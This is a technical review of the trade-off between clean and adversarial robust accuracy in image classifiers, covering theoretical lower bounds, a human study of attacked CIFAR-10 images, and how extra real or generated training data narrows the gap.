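Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a given set of images. If an attacker can turn a cat and a horse into the same picture, a classifier can get at most one of them right under attack. The method connects every such pair and then selects as many pairs as possible without using any image twice. With k images in each of two classes and m selected pairs,

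$$\text{lowest possible robust error} = \frac{m}{2k}$$

For example, if 200 pairs were selected among 2,000 cats and 2,000 horses, any classifier would have an error of at least 5%. The bound is exact, meaning some classifier attains it. For 2,000 real CIFAR-10 training images of each animal, the bound stayed at zero up to a perturbation budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget.

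If no two images of different classes are within 2ε of each other, there are no pairs to select and the bound is zero. The distances Yang and colleagues found therefore imply a bound of zero for the whole CIFAR-10 training set at ε = 8/255.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, extended the method to more than two classes, where the same altered picture can come from images of several classes. They limited the total length of the change (the ℓ2 norm). On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the lowest possible error was zero at limits of 1.0 and 2.0, while the best classifiers with mathematically proven robustness had errors of 60% and 80%. The 2.0 limit includes every change allowed at 8/255 per value, because changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a length of only 1.74.

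Existing training methods thus fall far short of what is possible on these images. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, found a smaller shortfall when they measured the loss that networks minimize in training instead of the number of mistakes, so the choice of loss explains only part of the shortfall. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalize, and that the amount of training data matters for this.

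All these bounds treat a finite set of images as if it were the whole population, so they have the same weakness as the distance measurements. Two other studies tried to estimate limits for the population itself.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimated that overlap between the classes limits provable robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49%. This estimate is weak evidence for a limit. They made it by spreading each known image into a smooth cloud of possible images, and with so few images in 3,072 dimensions, the result depends heavily on how wide the clouds are. Their strictest definition also counts an image as lost if its label is at all uncertain. The best model of Bartoldson and colleagues withstands AutoAttack on 73.7% of test images at 8/255, so the estimate can be right only if AutoAttack misses successful attacks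 on at least 6% of test images.

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used a dataset in which several people labeled each CIFAR-10 test image. They found that the errors of leading models are concentrated on images about which people disagree. If a classifier makes some clean errors, an attacker can also make it fail on nearby images by pushing them into the region it gets wrong. Assuming that the errors of any learnable classifier are concentrated in the same way, Zhang and Evans calculated an upper limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 much lower than earlier estimates that ignored labels. But the calculation assumes a minimum clean error, so it cannot show that robustness causes clean errors.

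### What people see in attacked images

Researchers have mostly set perturbation budgets by judgment and convention. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses a budget of 3/255 for grayscale tissue images to avoid changing their true labels, but keeps 8/255 for CIFAR-10 because earlier work used it.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked this convention by showing attacked images to people. Their best model had 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified these altered images, rated their confidence as low or high, and then classified the originals. GPT-4 also classified the altered images.

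An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label or one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid because they no longer showed their label. In 39% of these, most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. One picture of a horse, for example, now looked like a dog. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognize.

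The three people classified about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the limit of about 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict as models and datasets grow.

However, the attack caused only some of the human errors. The raters' accuracy on the altered images was about 25% lower than on the originals, so roughly a third or more of their mistakes would probably have happened anyway. Many of the 2,629 images were hard to recognize even before they were altered.

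The study also used only three raters, all from the research team, and nobody tested the assumption about the other 7,371 images. The altered images came from attacks on a single, very robust network, which probably made them more misleading to people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The share of invalid images may therefore be lower for less robust models. But AutoAttack is designed to fool the network rather than people, so an attack meant to change what people see might succeed on more than 727 images.

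### Why the two findings are compatible

The human study is compatible with the distance measurements, because an attacker can make a horse look like a dog without reaching an existing photograph of a dog. The closest horse and dog are at least 54 steps apart, and the attacker changes the horse by at most 8 steps, so the altered picture remains at least 46 steps away from every dog in the training set.

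People recognize a dog by shapes and textures, which an attacker can suggest through small, coordinated changes to thousands of pixel values. But the distance between two photographs depends only on the pixel value that differs most, so even two photographs of dogs can be far apart if their backgrounds differ. Distances between existing photographs therefore don't show how small a change is enough to make one class look like another. As related evidence, *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes altered versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes but different robust accuracy.

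The two approaches also define the correct answer differently. The benchmark keeps the original label, so "horse" still counts as correct for the picture that now looks like a dog. The nearest-photograph rule gives this answer, and such a rule could have perfect clean accuracy as long as no real photograph of a dog lies within 8 steps of the horse. CIFAR-10 contains no such photograph, but nobody knows how common such photographs are among all those that could occur.

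Even if they never occur, the rule would have to tell real dogs from horses that an attacker has made to look like dogs. A network that recognizes objects roughly as people do cannot do this. Learning the distinction might take a much larger network or far more images, so training may not find a perfect classifier even if one exists.

### From robust to clean accuracy

Invalid images at test time limit robust accuracy. If every classifier failed on the 727 invalid images, robust accuracy could not exceed 92.7%. This limit does not explain the lost clean accuracy, which is measured only on unaltered images.

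Clean accuracy can suffer if the attacks used in training change the correct answer for an image. Adversarial training would then require the network to answer "horse" for an altered horse picture that looks like a dog, which could make the network less accurate on real dogs. TRADES would have a similar problem, because it penalizes the network for giving different answers to the original and altered pictures. More data would not remove this conflict, since the attack can also change the correct answers for the added images.

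There is still very little evidence that this happens. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step attack used in training to one test image of a horse, and the result looked like either a horse or a dog. They call their results on training attacks preliminary and do not estimate how common such images are. Training attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and early in training they target a network that is not yet robust, so invalid images are probably rarer in training than in the test. They could also do less damage than their share of the training set suggests, because the network also trains on many correctly labeled dogs.

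Invalid images are unlikely to explain the whole loss, because clean accuracy also falls at budgets that seem too small to change what object an image shows. On Restricted ImageNet, with a budget of about 1.3/255 per pixel value, Yang and colleagues measured 93.5% clean accuracy after standard training and 90.3% after adversarial training, which gave 82.3% robust accuracy. The small gap that Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255 also supports this.

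For larger budgets, researchers could test the explanation directly by removing invalid images from adversarial training and measuring whether clean accuracy rises. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images but do not report trying it.

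## What additional real images recover

Some of the lost clean accuracy may be permanent, but the rest may come from a shortage of data, and researchers can measure that part by adding real images. Most of these experiments add 500,000 unlabeled images to the CIFAR-10 training set. Carmon and colleagues selected them from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset collected from the internet, and used robust self-training (RST), in which a standard network supplies pseudo-labels for the extra images.

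### Half a million extra images on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues compare the main training methods with and without the extra images, using WRN-28-10 networks and a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | 500,000 with pseudo-labels | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
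| Adversarial training | 500,000 with pseudo-labels | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | 500,000 with pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Consistency training | 500,000 without pseudo-labels | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Adding pseudo-labeled images raises both clean and robust accuracy under both robust training methods. The next table shows how much of the clean-accuracy gap this closes. The stricter comparison is always between models trained on the same images.

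| Clean-accuracy gap | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Without extra images | 7.9 points | 11.2 points |
| With extra images, against a standard model on the original data | 3.4 points (57% closed) | 5.5 points (51% closed) |
| With extra images, against a standard model with the same extra images | 4.6 points (42% closed) | 6.7 points (40% closed) |

The adversarially trained network misclassifies 820 of the 10,000 test images when trained with the extra images, compared with 1,270 without them. The standard network trained with the same extra images misclassifies 360.

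The 84.9% clean accuracy that Carmon and colleagues give for TRADES comes from the network Zhang and colleagues released, which is slightly larger than the one used for RST. Carmon and colleagues also retrained TRADES on WRN-28-10 without extra images and got 84.5% clean and 54.1% robust accuracy, compared with 89.7% clean and 62.5% robust accuracy under the same attack for RST. Their standard network reached 96.0% on the original data and 96.4% with the extra images. The extra images therefore recover 45% of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training on the original data. If the standard network gets the extra images too, the gap between standard and robust training shrinks by 42%.

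The result for plain adversarial training is less certain. The network with 87.3% clean accuracy trained only on altered images, whereas RST gave equal weight to clean and altered ones. Tsipras and colleagues found that mixing in clean images raises clean accuracy even without new data, so some of RST's 4.5-point gain may come from the different loss. The TRADES comparison avoids this problem because its objective includes the clean loss in both cases.

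The training recipe also affects how much clean accuracy the additional images recover. Uesato and colleagues also used Tiny Images, but they selected the pictures differently from Carmon and colleagues and used a different robust loss. Carmon and colleagues report that the two groups' best models differed by about one point in robust accuracy, but that Uesato and colleagues' model was about 3 points lower in clean accuracy.

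### Stronger tests and larger networks

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, repeated the experiment with TRADES and a stronger test that combines AutoAttack with another attack. They also tried a much larger network, WRN-70-16, and CutMix, which replaces part of one training image with a piece of another.

| Network | Original data: clean / robust | With 500,000 extra images: clean / robust |
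|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.3% / 54.4% | 89.4% / 63.1% |
| WRN-28-10 with CutMix | 86.1% / 57.5% | 89.9% / 62.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.0% / 57.2% | 90.5% / 65.9% |
| WRN-70-16 with CutMix | 87.3% / 60.1% | 92.2% / 66.6% |

The first row closely matches the earlier results, so a weak attack does not explain the gains. A larger network and CutMix together raise clean accuracy by 2.9 points without the extra images, which add another 5.0 points. Even the best model, at 92.2%, is 4.2 points below the smaller standard network that Carmon and colleagues trained with the extra images. The gap to a standard WRN-70-16 is probably wider, but Rebuffi and colleagues did not train one.

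Their training curves suggest one way extra images help. Without them, robust accuracy on the test images starts to fall about two-thirds of the way through training, while robust accuracy on the training images still rises. This is called robust overfitting, and it disappears completely when the 500,000 images are added. Clean test accuracy keeps improving throughout, so researchers who stop training early to save robustness probably give up some clean accuracy. In one full run without extra images, Carmon and colleagues got 85.8% clean and 50.8% robust accuracy, while an early-stopped run with somewhat different settings gave 84.5% and 54.1%. The extra images remove the need to stop early, which may account for about a point of the clean gain.

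Carmon and colleagues also tested a defense whose guarantees do not depend on which attacks researchers try. They trained networks to give stable answers under random noise, then identified, with high statistical confidence, the images on which no attack within a set limit could succeed. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7% and guaranteed robust accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%. The gain in clean accuracy closes only 15% of the 18-point gap to the standard network's 96.0%, so the share that data can recover depends strongly on the method.

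### How the extra images were chosen

Tiny Images contains about 79 million color pictures, which its creators collected through keyword searches and shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labeled subset of it, so the remaining pictures come from the same source, but most show none of the ten classes, and their keywords are unreliable labels.

To find suitable pictures, Carmon and colleagues trained a network to sort images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes and an eleventh class for everything else. Their examples of the eleventh class were a million random pictures whose keywords do not occur in CIFAR-10. The network could tell CIFAR-10 images from other pictures with 93.8% accuracy. They removed near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images, which left about 66 million candidates. Then, for each class, they took the 50,000 pictures that the network assigned to it most confidently.

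Many of the pictures selected as frogs or deer show something else, though Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90% to 95% of all the selected pictures are relevant. Selecting by confidence also favors pictures that a standard network can already classify, which may be one reason they improve standard training so little. If so, a more varied set of extra images might help the standard network more and make the stricter yardstick harder to reach.

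Carmon and colleagues varied the relevance of the extra images by replacing some of them with random ones from Tiny Images. They used a smaller network, WRN-40-2, which had 81.3% clean and 52.1% robust accuracy without extra data. Completely random images gave almost no benefit but did no harm. When half the images were relevant, robustness still improved noticeably, and when 80% were relevant, the results were close to those with the original set.

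Carmon and colleagues also varied the number of extra images. On WRN-28-10, 100,000 extra images gave about half the improvement of 500,000. With 40,000, the result was worse than the baseline, probably because the training settings did not suit such a small set. The benefit seemed to level off around 500,000, but they warn against extrapolating from this. They had not tuned the settings for each amount, a larger network or longer training might have made better use of the images, and Tiny Images did not contain many more relevant images.

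MIT withdrew the collection in 2020 because it contained offensive pictures and derogatory labels, and asked researchers to stop using it. Rebuffi and colleagues still used the 500,000-image selection a year later, but anyone who follows the request has to find extra images elsewhere.

### Why pseudo-labels matter

The network in the last row of the first table was trained with the same 500,000 extra images, but without pseudo-labels. This method, called consistency training, applies the TRADES penalty for changed predictions to all images and the ordinary loss only to the labeled ones. Robust accuracy was 56.5%, slightly above ordinary TRADES, but clean accuracy was 83.2%, slightly below. On the smaller WRN-40-2, the extra images raised robust accuracy from 52.1% to 53.6% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged (81.3% and 81.5%).

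This fits the theoretical argument that unlabeled images can make a classifier more stable but cannot by themselves correct its clean errors. Carmon and colleagues add that a robust network never becomes accurate enough on clean images to produce good labels for its own training. They also tried rewarding the network for confident answers on the unlabeled images, which lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

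The pseudo-labels in RST come from a much better teacher, a standard network with 96.0% clean accuracy. That network learned from the same 50,000 labeled images, so the pseudo-labels contain no new human judgments. They let the robust network learn from the standard network's predictions on ten times as many images.

The teacher can be trained with far fewer labels. Carmon and colleagues kept between 2,000 and 32,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels and treated the remaining training images as unlabeled. With 8,000 labels, RST matched the robust accuracy of the best method using all 50,000 labels and no extra images, and with 2,000 it was only about 2 points lower. With so few labels, the robust network even had slightly higher clean accuracy than its teacher.

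By the first measure, the gap had therefore closed at the full budget of 8/255. But a standard network trained on the extra images would probably improve too, especially when starting with so few labels. The network that selected the extra images had also used all the CIFAR-10 labels, so the experiment overstates what someone with only 2,000 labels could do.

### Inputs and labels on SVHN

SVHN allows a cleaner test because all its extra images have true labels. Its core training set has about 73,000 photographs of house numbers, and its extra set has another 531,000 that are easier to classify. Carmon and colleagues trained a smaller network, WRN-16-8, on the core set alone, on both sets with pseudo-labels for the extra images, and on both sets with true labels. They trained the robust networks using TRADES with a budget of 4/255.

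| Training images | Standard: clean | TRADES: clean | TRADES: robust | Clean-accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core set | 96.6% | 94.7% | 75.3% | 1.9 points |
| Core set and extra images with pseudo-labels | 97.1% | 97.1% | 86.0% | 0.0 points |
| Core set and extra images with true labels | 98.2% | 97.5% | 86.4% | 0.7 points |

Extra images with true labels raised the robust network's clean accuracy by 2.8 points and its robust accuracy by 11.1 points. With pseudo-labels, the gains were 2.4 and 10.7 points. The standard network gained 1.6 points with true labels but only 0.5 with pseudo-labels. For robust training, the extra images therefore mattered far more than correct labels, as the theory of self-training predicts.

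In the second row, the gap closes on both measures. This is the best result for the small-sample explanation, but the pseudo-labels are wrong for 1.6% of the extra images, and both networks train on those errors. Their equal accuracy may therefore reflect a limit set by the labels. With true labels, the standard network is again more accurate by 0.7 points, well above the variation of 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs, and the extra data close 63% of the original gap.

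The networks trained with random noise show the same pattern, with larger gaps of 6.5 points on the core set, 3.9 with pseudo-labels and 4.6 with true labels. The perturbation budget also matters when comparing SVHN with CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues got weak and inconsistent results on SVHN at 8/255, so they used 4/255.

### The gap as the labeled set grows

Raghunathan and colleagues measured how the gap in clean accuracy depends on the number of labeled images. They trained WRN-40-2 networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set and on subsets as small as 1,250 images, one-fortieth of the full set. Their adversarial training gave equal weight to clean and altered images. They kept the alterations small because a network of this size could not fit the training images under stronger attacks.

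The gap in clean accuracy shrank as the training set grew, as the small-sample explanation predicts. But a gap remained even with the full training set, and the perturbation budgets were far below 8/255. Tsipras and colleagues found instead that the gap grew with more data, and the model of Chen and colleagues allows for either trend.

Adding the 500,000 pseudo-labeled images helped most where labeled data were scarce. The improvement in clean accuracy over adversarial training was about three times as large with the small subsets as with the large ones. With the full labeled set, RST had higher clean accuracy than standard training at both budgets:

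| Budget | Standard: clean | Adversarial training: clean / robust | RST: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 94.63% | 94.15% / 85.59% | 95.58% / 88.74% |
| 2/255 | 94.63% | 92.69% / 77.87% | 95.15% / 83.50% |

At these budgets, extra images more than restore the lost clean accuracy when the baseline is a standard network trained without them. A stricter comparison would use a standard WRN-40-2 trained with the same extra images, which Raghunathan and colleagues do not report. On the larger WRN-28-10, the images raised standard accuracy by 0.4 points in Carmon and colleagues' runs and by 1.2 points in the first table above. A similar gain would put the standard WRN-40-2 between 95.0% and 95.8%. Both RST results fall in that range, so it is unclear whether any gap remains.

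For some attacks, robust training does not lower clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts of the image. Without extra data, robust training gave 95.0% clean and 73.9% robust accuracy, compared with 94.6% and 0.2% for standard training. RST raised clean accuracy to 95.8% and robust accuracy to 75.1%.

### Pre-training on other photographs

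Extra images can greatly improve robustness without improving clean accuracy. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a WRN-28-10 on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs in 1,000 classes, after shrinking the photographs to the size of CIFAR-10 images. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for just five passes through the data.

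| Clean / robust accuracy | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training after adversarial pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0% / 0.0% | 87.3% / 45.8% | 87.1% / 57.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.0% / 0.0% | 59.1% / 24.3% | 59.2% / 33.5% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 11.6 points, nearly as much as with RST and plain adversarial training, but the clean-accuracy gap stayed at about 9 points. On CIFAR-100 it stayed at about 22. (The gain in robustness may be somewhat smaller than it looks. An attack with 1,000 restarts lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 57.4% to 52.9% on a tenth of the test images.)

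The ImageNet pictures did not need to resemble those in CIFAR-10. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet and repeated the experiment on a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about one point. So resistance to small changes seems to carry over between different sets of objects.

RST's pseudo-labels for the ten classes provide more specific knowledge, such as what separates a cat from a dog, which may be why RST also improves clean accuracy. However, the two methods also differ in their loss and in how long they train on the extra images, so the comparison cannot establish the reason.

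### Training on a billion images

Half a million images is a small dataset by current standards. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained networks on more than a billion web images and tested them on full-size ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The networks are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together.

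To keep the computation manageable, the researchers trained mostly on shrunken images with a one-step or two-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Web pictures come with captions instead of class labels, so they used a text network from CLIP, a method that learns to match pictures with their descriptions. They kept the text network fixed and trained the image network to match each attacked picture with its own caption.

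| Network | Added to ImageNet's 1.3 million images | Length of main training phase | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 1× | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 1× | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 3× | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 10× | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H (larger) | None | 1× | 76.5% | 54.9% |
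| ViT-H (larger) | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 3× | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-H (larger) | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 20× | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise with every increase in data, but only the first two rows isolate the effect of data. With the same network and amount of training, ten times as many images added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy. The larger gains came with both more images and longer training. The benefits of each probably depend on the other, since Wang and colleagues found that training longer on the original ImageNet images brought diminishing returns.

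The largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained only on ImageNet, had 78.9% and 59.6%. A ViT-H with the same final training phase matched the largest network's clean accuracy but had 69.8% robust accuracy, so the last increase in network size improved only robustness.

These results do not show how much of the clean-accuracy gap closed, because Wang and colleagues did not train standard networks on the same images. A standard network would also benefit from a billion more images, so the gap may have narrowed by much less than the 6.8 points that ViT-H gained. Some of the remaining loss at this scale comes from using shrunken images in the main phase of training to save computation. A smaller transformer reached 75.5% clean and 54.5% robust accuracy when trained on full-size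 images throughout, compared with 73.0% and 52.5% when the main phase used shrunken ones.

Later work applies the same idea to models that combine images and language. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) adversarially trains a CLIP model on DataComp-1B, then adversarially trains a system that answers questions about images. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) starts from an existing CLIP model and trains it to match attacked web images with their captions, whereas earlier methods used labeled classes. The original CLIP is a natural first baseline for a model fine-tuned this way, but a stricter baseline would be the same CLIP after ordinary training on the same captioned images.

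## How a generator trained on the same images can help

The extra images in the experiments so far came from outside CIFAR-10. Researchers can also train a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and use it to produce new ones. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) found that adding a million such images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.4% to 60.7% and improved its clean accuracy.

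It is puzzling that the generator helps, because its output depends only on the 50,000 training images, its own design and random numbers. A generator that memorized the training set would return copies, which add nothing. Any benefit must come from the generator's design or from better use of the information already in the images.

### The method

Gowal and colleagues follow the recipe of robust self-training, with a generator in place of the internet collection. They train the generator and a normal classifier on the original images and draw 100,000 new images per class. The normal classifier, which has 95.7% clean accuracy, supplies the pseudo-labels. They then train the robust network on a mixture of original and generated images:

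$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{original}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\,\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_{\text{normal}}(x))\Big]$$

The weight α is the share of original images in each training batch. With α = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training, and with α = 0 the network trains on generated images alone. A higher α makes the batch more realistic but repeats the same 50,000 images more often. (In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the TRADES loss replaces the worst-case loss in both terms.)

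### When generated images would be good enough

Gowal and colleagues state four conditions under which unlimited generated images would give a network as robust as unlimited real ones:

- The normal classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generator produces every kind of image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.
- The generator never produces an image that an attacker could reach from a realistic one and that the normal classifier labels differently.
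- The generator has some chance, however small, of producing images close to any realistic image.

Correct labels and exact frequencies are enough for a network of any size, because training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones. A network with unlimited capacity does not need exact frequencies if no labels conflict within the attacker's reach and the generated images include every kind of realistic image. It can then fit all the generated images without a robust error. Unrealistic images do not harm such a network, but they take up capacity in a smaller one. Rebuffi and colleagues had already proposed the conditions on labels, conflicts and coverage.

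The labels can be quite inaccurate. When a normal classifier with only 74.5% accuracy supplied them, the WRN-28-10 still reached 58.2% robust accuracy. Using a classifier 21 points more accurate raised that by only about 2.6 points. To test the role of capacity, Gowal and colleagues treated one generator's output as the real data and made 99% of the training images crude fakes. When the other 1% covered all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17 points more robust than a ResNet-18.

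However, the conditions assume that the generator covers realistic images missing from its training set. They do not explain how it could learn to do so from 50,000 examples.

### Blurry samples and better generators

Even a crude generator helps a little. Gowal and colleagues compressed each training image to 200 numbers, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class, and turned random samples from these distributions back into images. The generated images are extremely blurry and preserve little more than the average image of each class and the way pairs of pixels vary together. Mixing them into training batches that were 80% original images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points, to 55.4%.

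That is more than twice the standard deviation of 0.39 points between runs. Choosing the best of several mixtures slightly overstates the result, but every mixture with 50% to 90% original images beat the baseline. Robust accuracy fell with fewer original images.

Gowal and colleagues then compared four modern generators. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. VDVAE learns to compress images into a code and reconstruct them from it. DDPM, an early diffusion model, learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into an image step by step.

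| Source of one million extra images | FID | Nearest neighbor is also generated | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.4% |
| Gaussian for each class | 117.6 | 99.7% | 55.4% |
| VDVAE | 26.4 | 75.9% | 55.5% |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.6 | 44.7% | 58.2% |
| DDPM | 3.2 | 41.5% | 60.7% |

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how far generated images are from real ones, using features computed by a standard image network. Lower is better. For the third column, Gowal and colleagues pooled equal numbers of training, test and generated images and measured how often a generated image's nearest neighbor was also generated. A perfect generator would score about a third. High values mean that the generated images resemble each other more than they resemble real photographs.

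The third column ranks the generators in the same order as robust accuracy, whereas FID wrongly puts StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM. Clean accuracy follows neither ranking exactly. It rose by up to 3.5 points with StyleGAN2, 2.1 with DDPM and 1.3 with BigGAN, but did not rise with VDVAE.

### New images between the old ones

One explanation is that generated images fill the space between the training images. A network can learn to resist attacks on 50,000 training images without learning a rule that works on other images. Training on images in between would make this less likely.

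If any intermediate image were enough, simple blends should work too. The method called mixup averages two training images and their labels, but earlier researchers found that it did not improve robust accuracy over ordinary cropping and flipping with early stopping. Gowal and colleagues found that 90% of mixup images had a training image as their nearest neighbor, compared with 29% of DDPM images. CutMix, which did help in the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, lies in between at 60%. So the added images apparently need to differ from the training images while remaining realistic. (Gowal and colleagues caution that distances between image features are an inaccurate measure of similarity.)

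DDPM images meet this requirement well enough to replace the real ones. A WRN-28-10 trained on a million DDPM images and no real images reached 58.4% robust accuracy, 4 points higher than one trained on the 50,000 real images. The DDPM must therefore have learned something general about photographs from its training set, but this explanation does not account for how it did so.

### Assumptions built into the generator

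A generator can add information beyond its training images if its design contains correct assumptions about them. In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) show how this works in linear models. They split the final robust model's error into two parts, one caused by wrong pseudo-labels and the other by differences between generated and real inputs.

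In linear regression with normally distributed inputs, the most accurate model has the true parameters θ₀, while the most robust one has

$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I + \gamma\,\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\theta_0$$

where Σ describes how the inputs vary and γ depends on the strength of the attack. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 1 and 10, and γ is 1. The robust model then keeps 50% of the first weight and 91% of the second. A learner needs labels to find θ₀, but it can estimate Σ from the inputs alone. Better knowledge of the inputs therefore improves the robust model even if it adds nothing about the labels.

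Suppose inputs far apart in the list are almost unrelated, as distant pixels often are. A generator that uses this fact can estimate Σ from the original data so accurately that, with many inputs, the error due to the generator becomes negligible next to the error due to the labels. A generator that only reproduces the correlations in the sample lacks this advantage. Ordinary adversarial training has no obvious way to use the assumption, but it can benefit from it indirectly by training on the generated data.

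The analysis also explains why the Gaussian images helped only in small amounts. Extra samples reduce random error but introduce the generator's systematic errors. Adding one generated sample for every ten real ones cuts the variance by about 9%, while the squared bias stays below 1% of its value with generated data alone. Adding nine generated samples for every real one cuts the variance by 90%, but the squared bias rises to 81% of that value. A poor generator can therefore help if its samples are few or have a low weight.

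Xing and colleagues tested the effect of weighting on real pictures of airplanes and cars. They had 1,000 labeled images and added 2,000 more, half of which showed neither airplanes nor cars. Robust accuracy was 76.1% with equal weights and 79.6% with the best weight.

*Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) found in simulations that the two-stage method beats adversarial training on labeled data alone when there are many input variables relative to labeled examples. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the theory to two-layer networks.

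For photographs, the evidence for this explanation is indirect. The best recent support comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), in which Huang, Chen and Lin extracted the features that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 computes while removing noise. Without any adversarial training, a simple linear classifier on these features withstood small attacks better than a standard network, but it was not competitive against larger attacks. The features were also less sensitive to fine detail, probably because the model had learned from noisy pictures.

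Huang and colleagues then added a term to adversarial training that rewards a classifier for having features similar to those of a diffusion model. Clean and robust accuracy both improved, even though the training set already contained images from the same diffusion model. The diffusion model had therefore learned something useful that its images did not fully convey. This fits the idea that learning to remove noise favors the coarse structure that robust classifiers need, but nobody has tested it by changing that bias while keeping the rest of the generator the same.

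### Robust overfitting

Like the 500,000 internet images, generated images prevent robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 20 million images from EDM, a newer diffusion model. The paper compared each network at its best epoch, chosen on held-out images, with the same network at its last. Every epoch covered 50,000 images, so the generated data did not lengthen training.

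| WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Best epoch: clean / robust | Last epoch: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| No generated images, 400 epochs | 84.4% / 54.6% | 82.2% / 44.9% |
| No generated images, 800 epochs | 83.6% / 53.1% | 82.2% / 44.6% |
| 20 million generated images, 400 epochs | 91.3% / 63.7% | 91.5% / 63.8% |
| 20 million generated images, 2,400 epochs | 92.6% / 67.3% | 92.5% / 67.3% |

Without generated images, the 400-epoch run peaked at epoch 86 and then lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy and 9.7 points of robust accuracy. With generated images, neither accuracy fell noticeably. Rebuffi and colleagues had seen clean accuracy keep rising during robust overfitting, so the effect of robust overfitting on clean accuracy seems to depend on the training settings.

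Generated images probably help by giving the network less opportunity to memorize its training images. In 400 epochs without generated images, the network trains on each original image 400 times. When generated images are mixed in, only a fifth of each batch is original, so the network trains on each original image about 80 times and on each generated image less than once on average.

Smaller amounts of generated data give partial protection. In a similar experiment with 100,000 images, clean accuracy still fell by 0.7 points and robust accuracy by 5.4 points from their best values. With 200,000 images, the losses were 0.2 and 0.8 points, and with 500,000, robust accuracy no longer fell.

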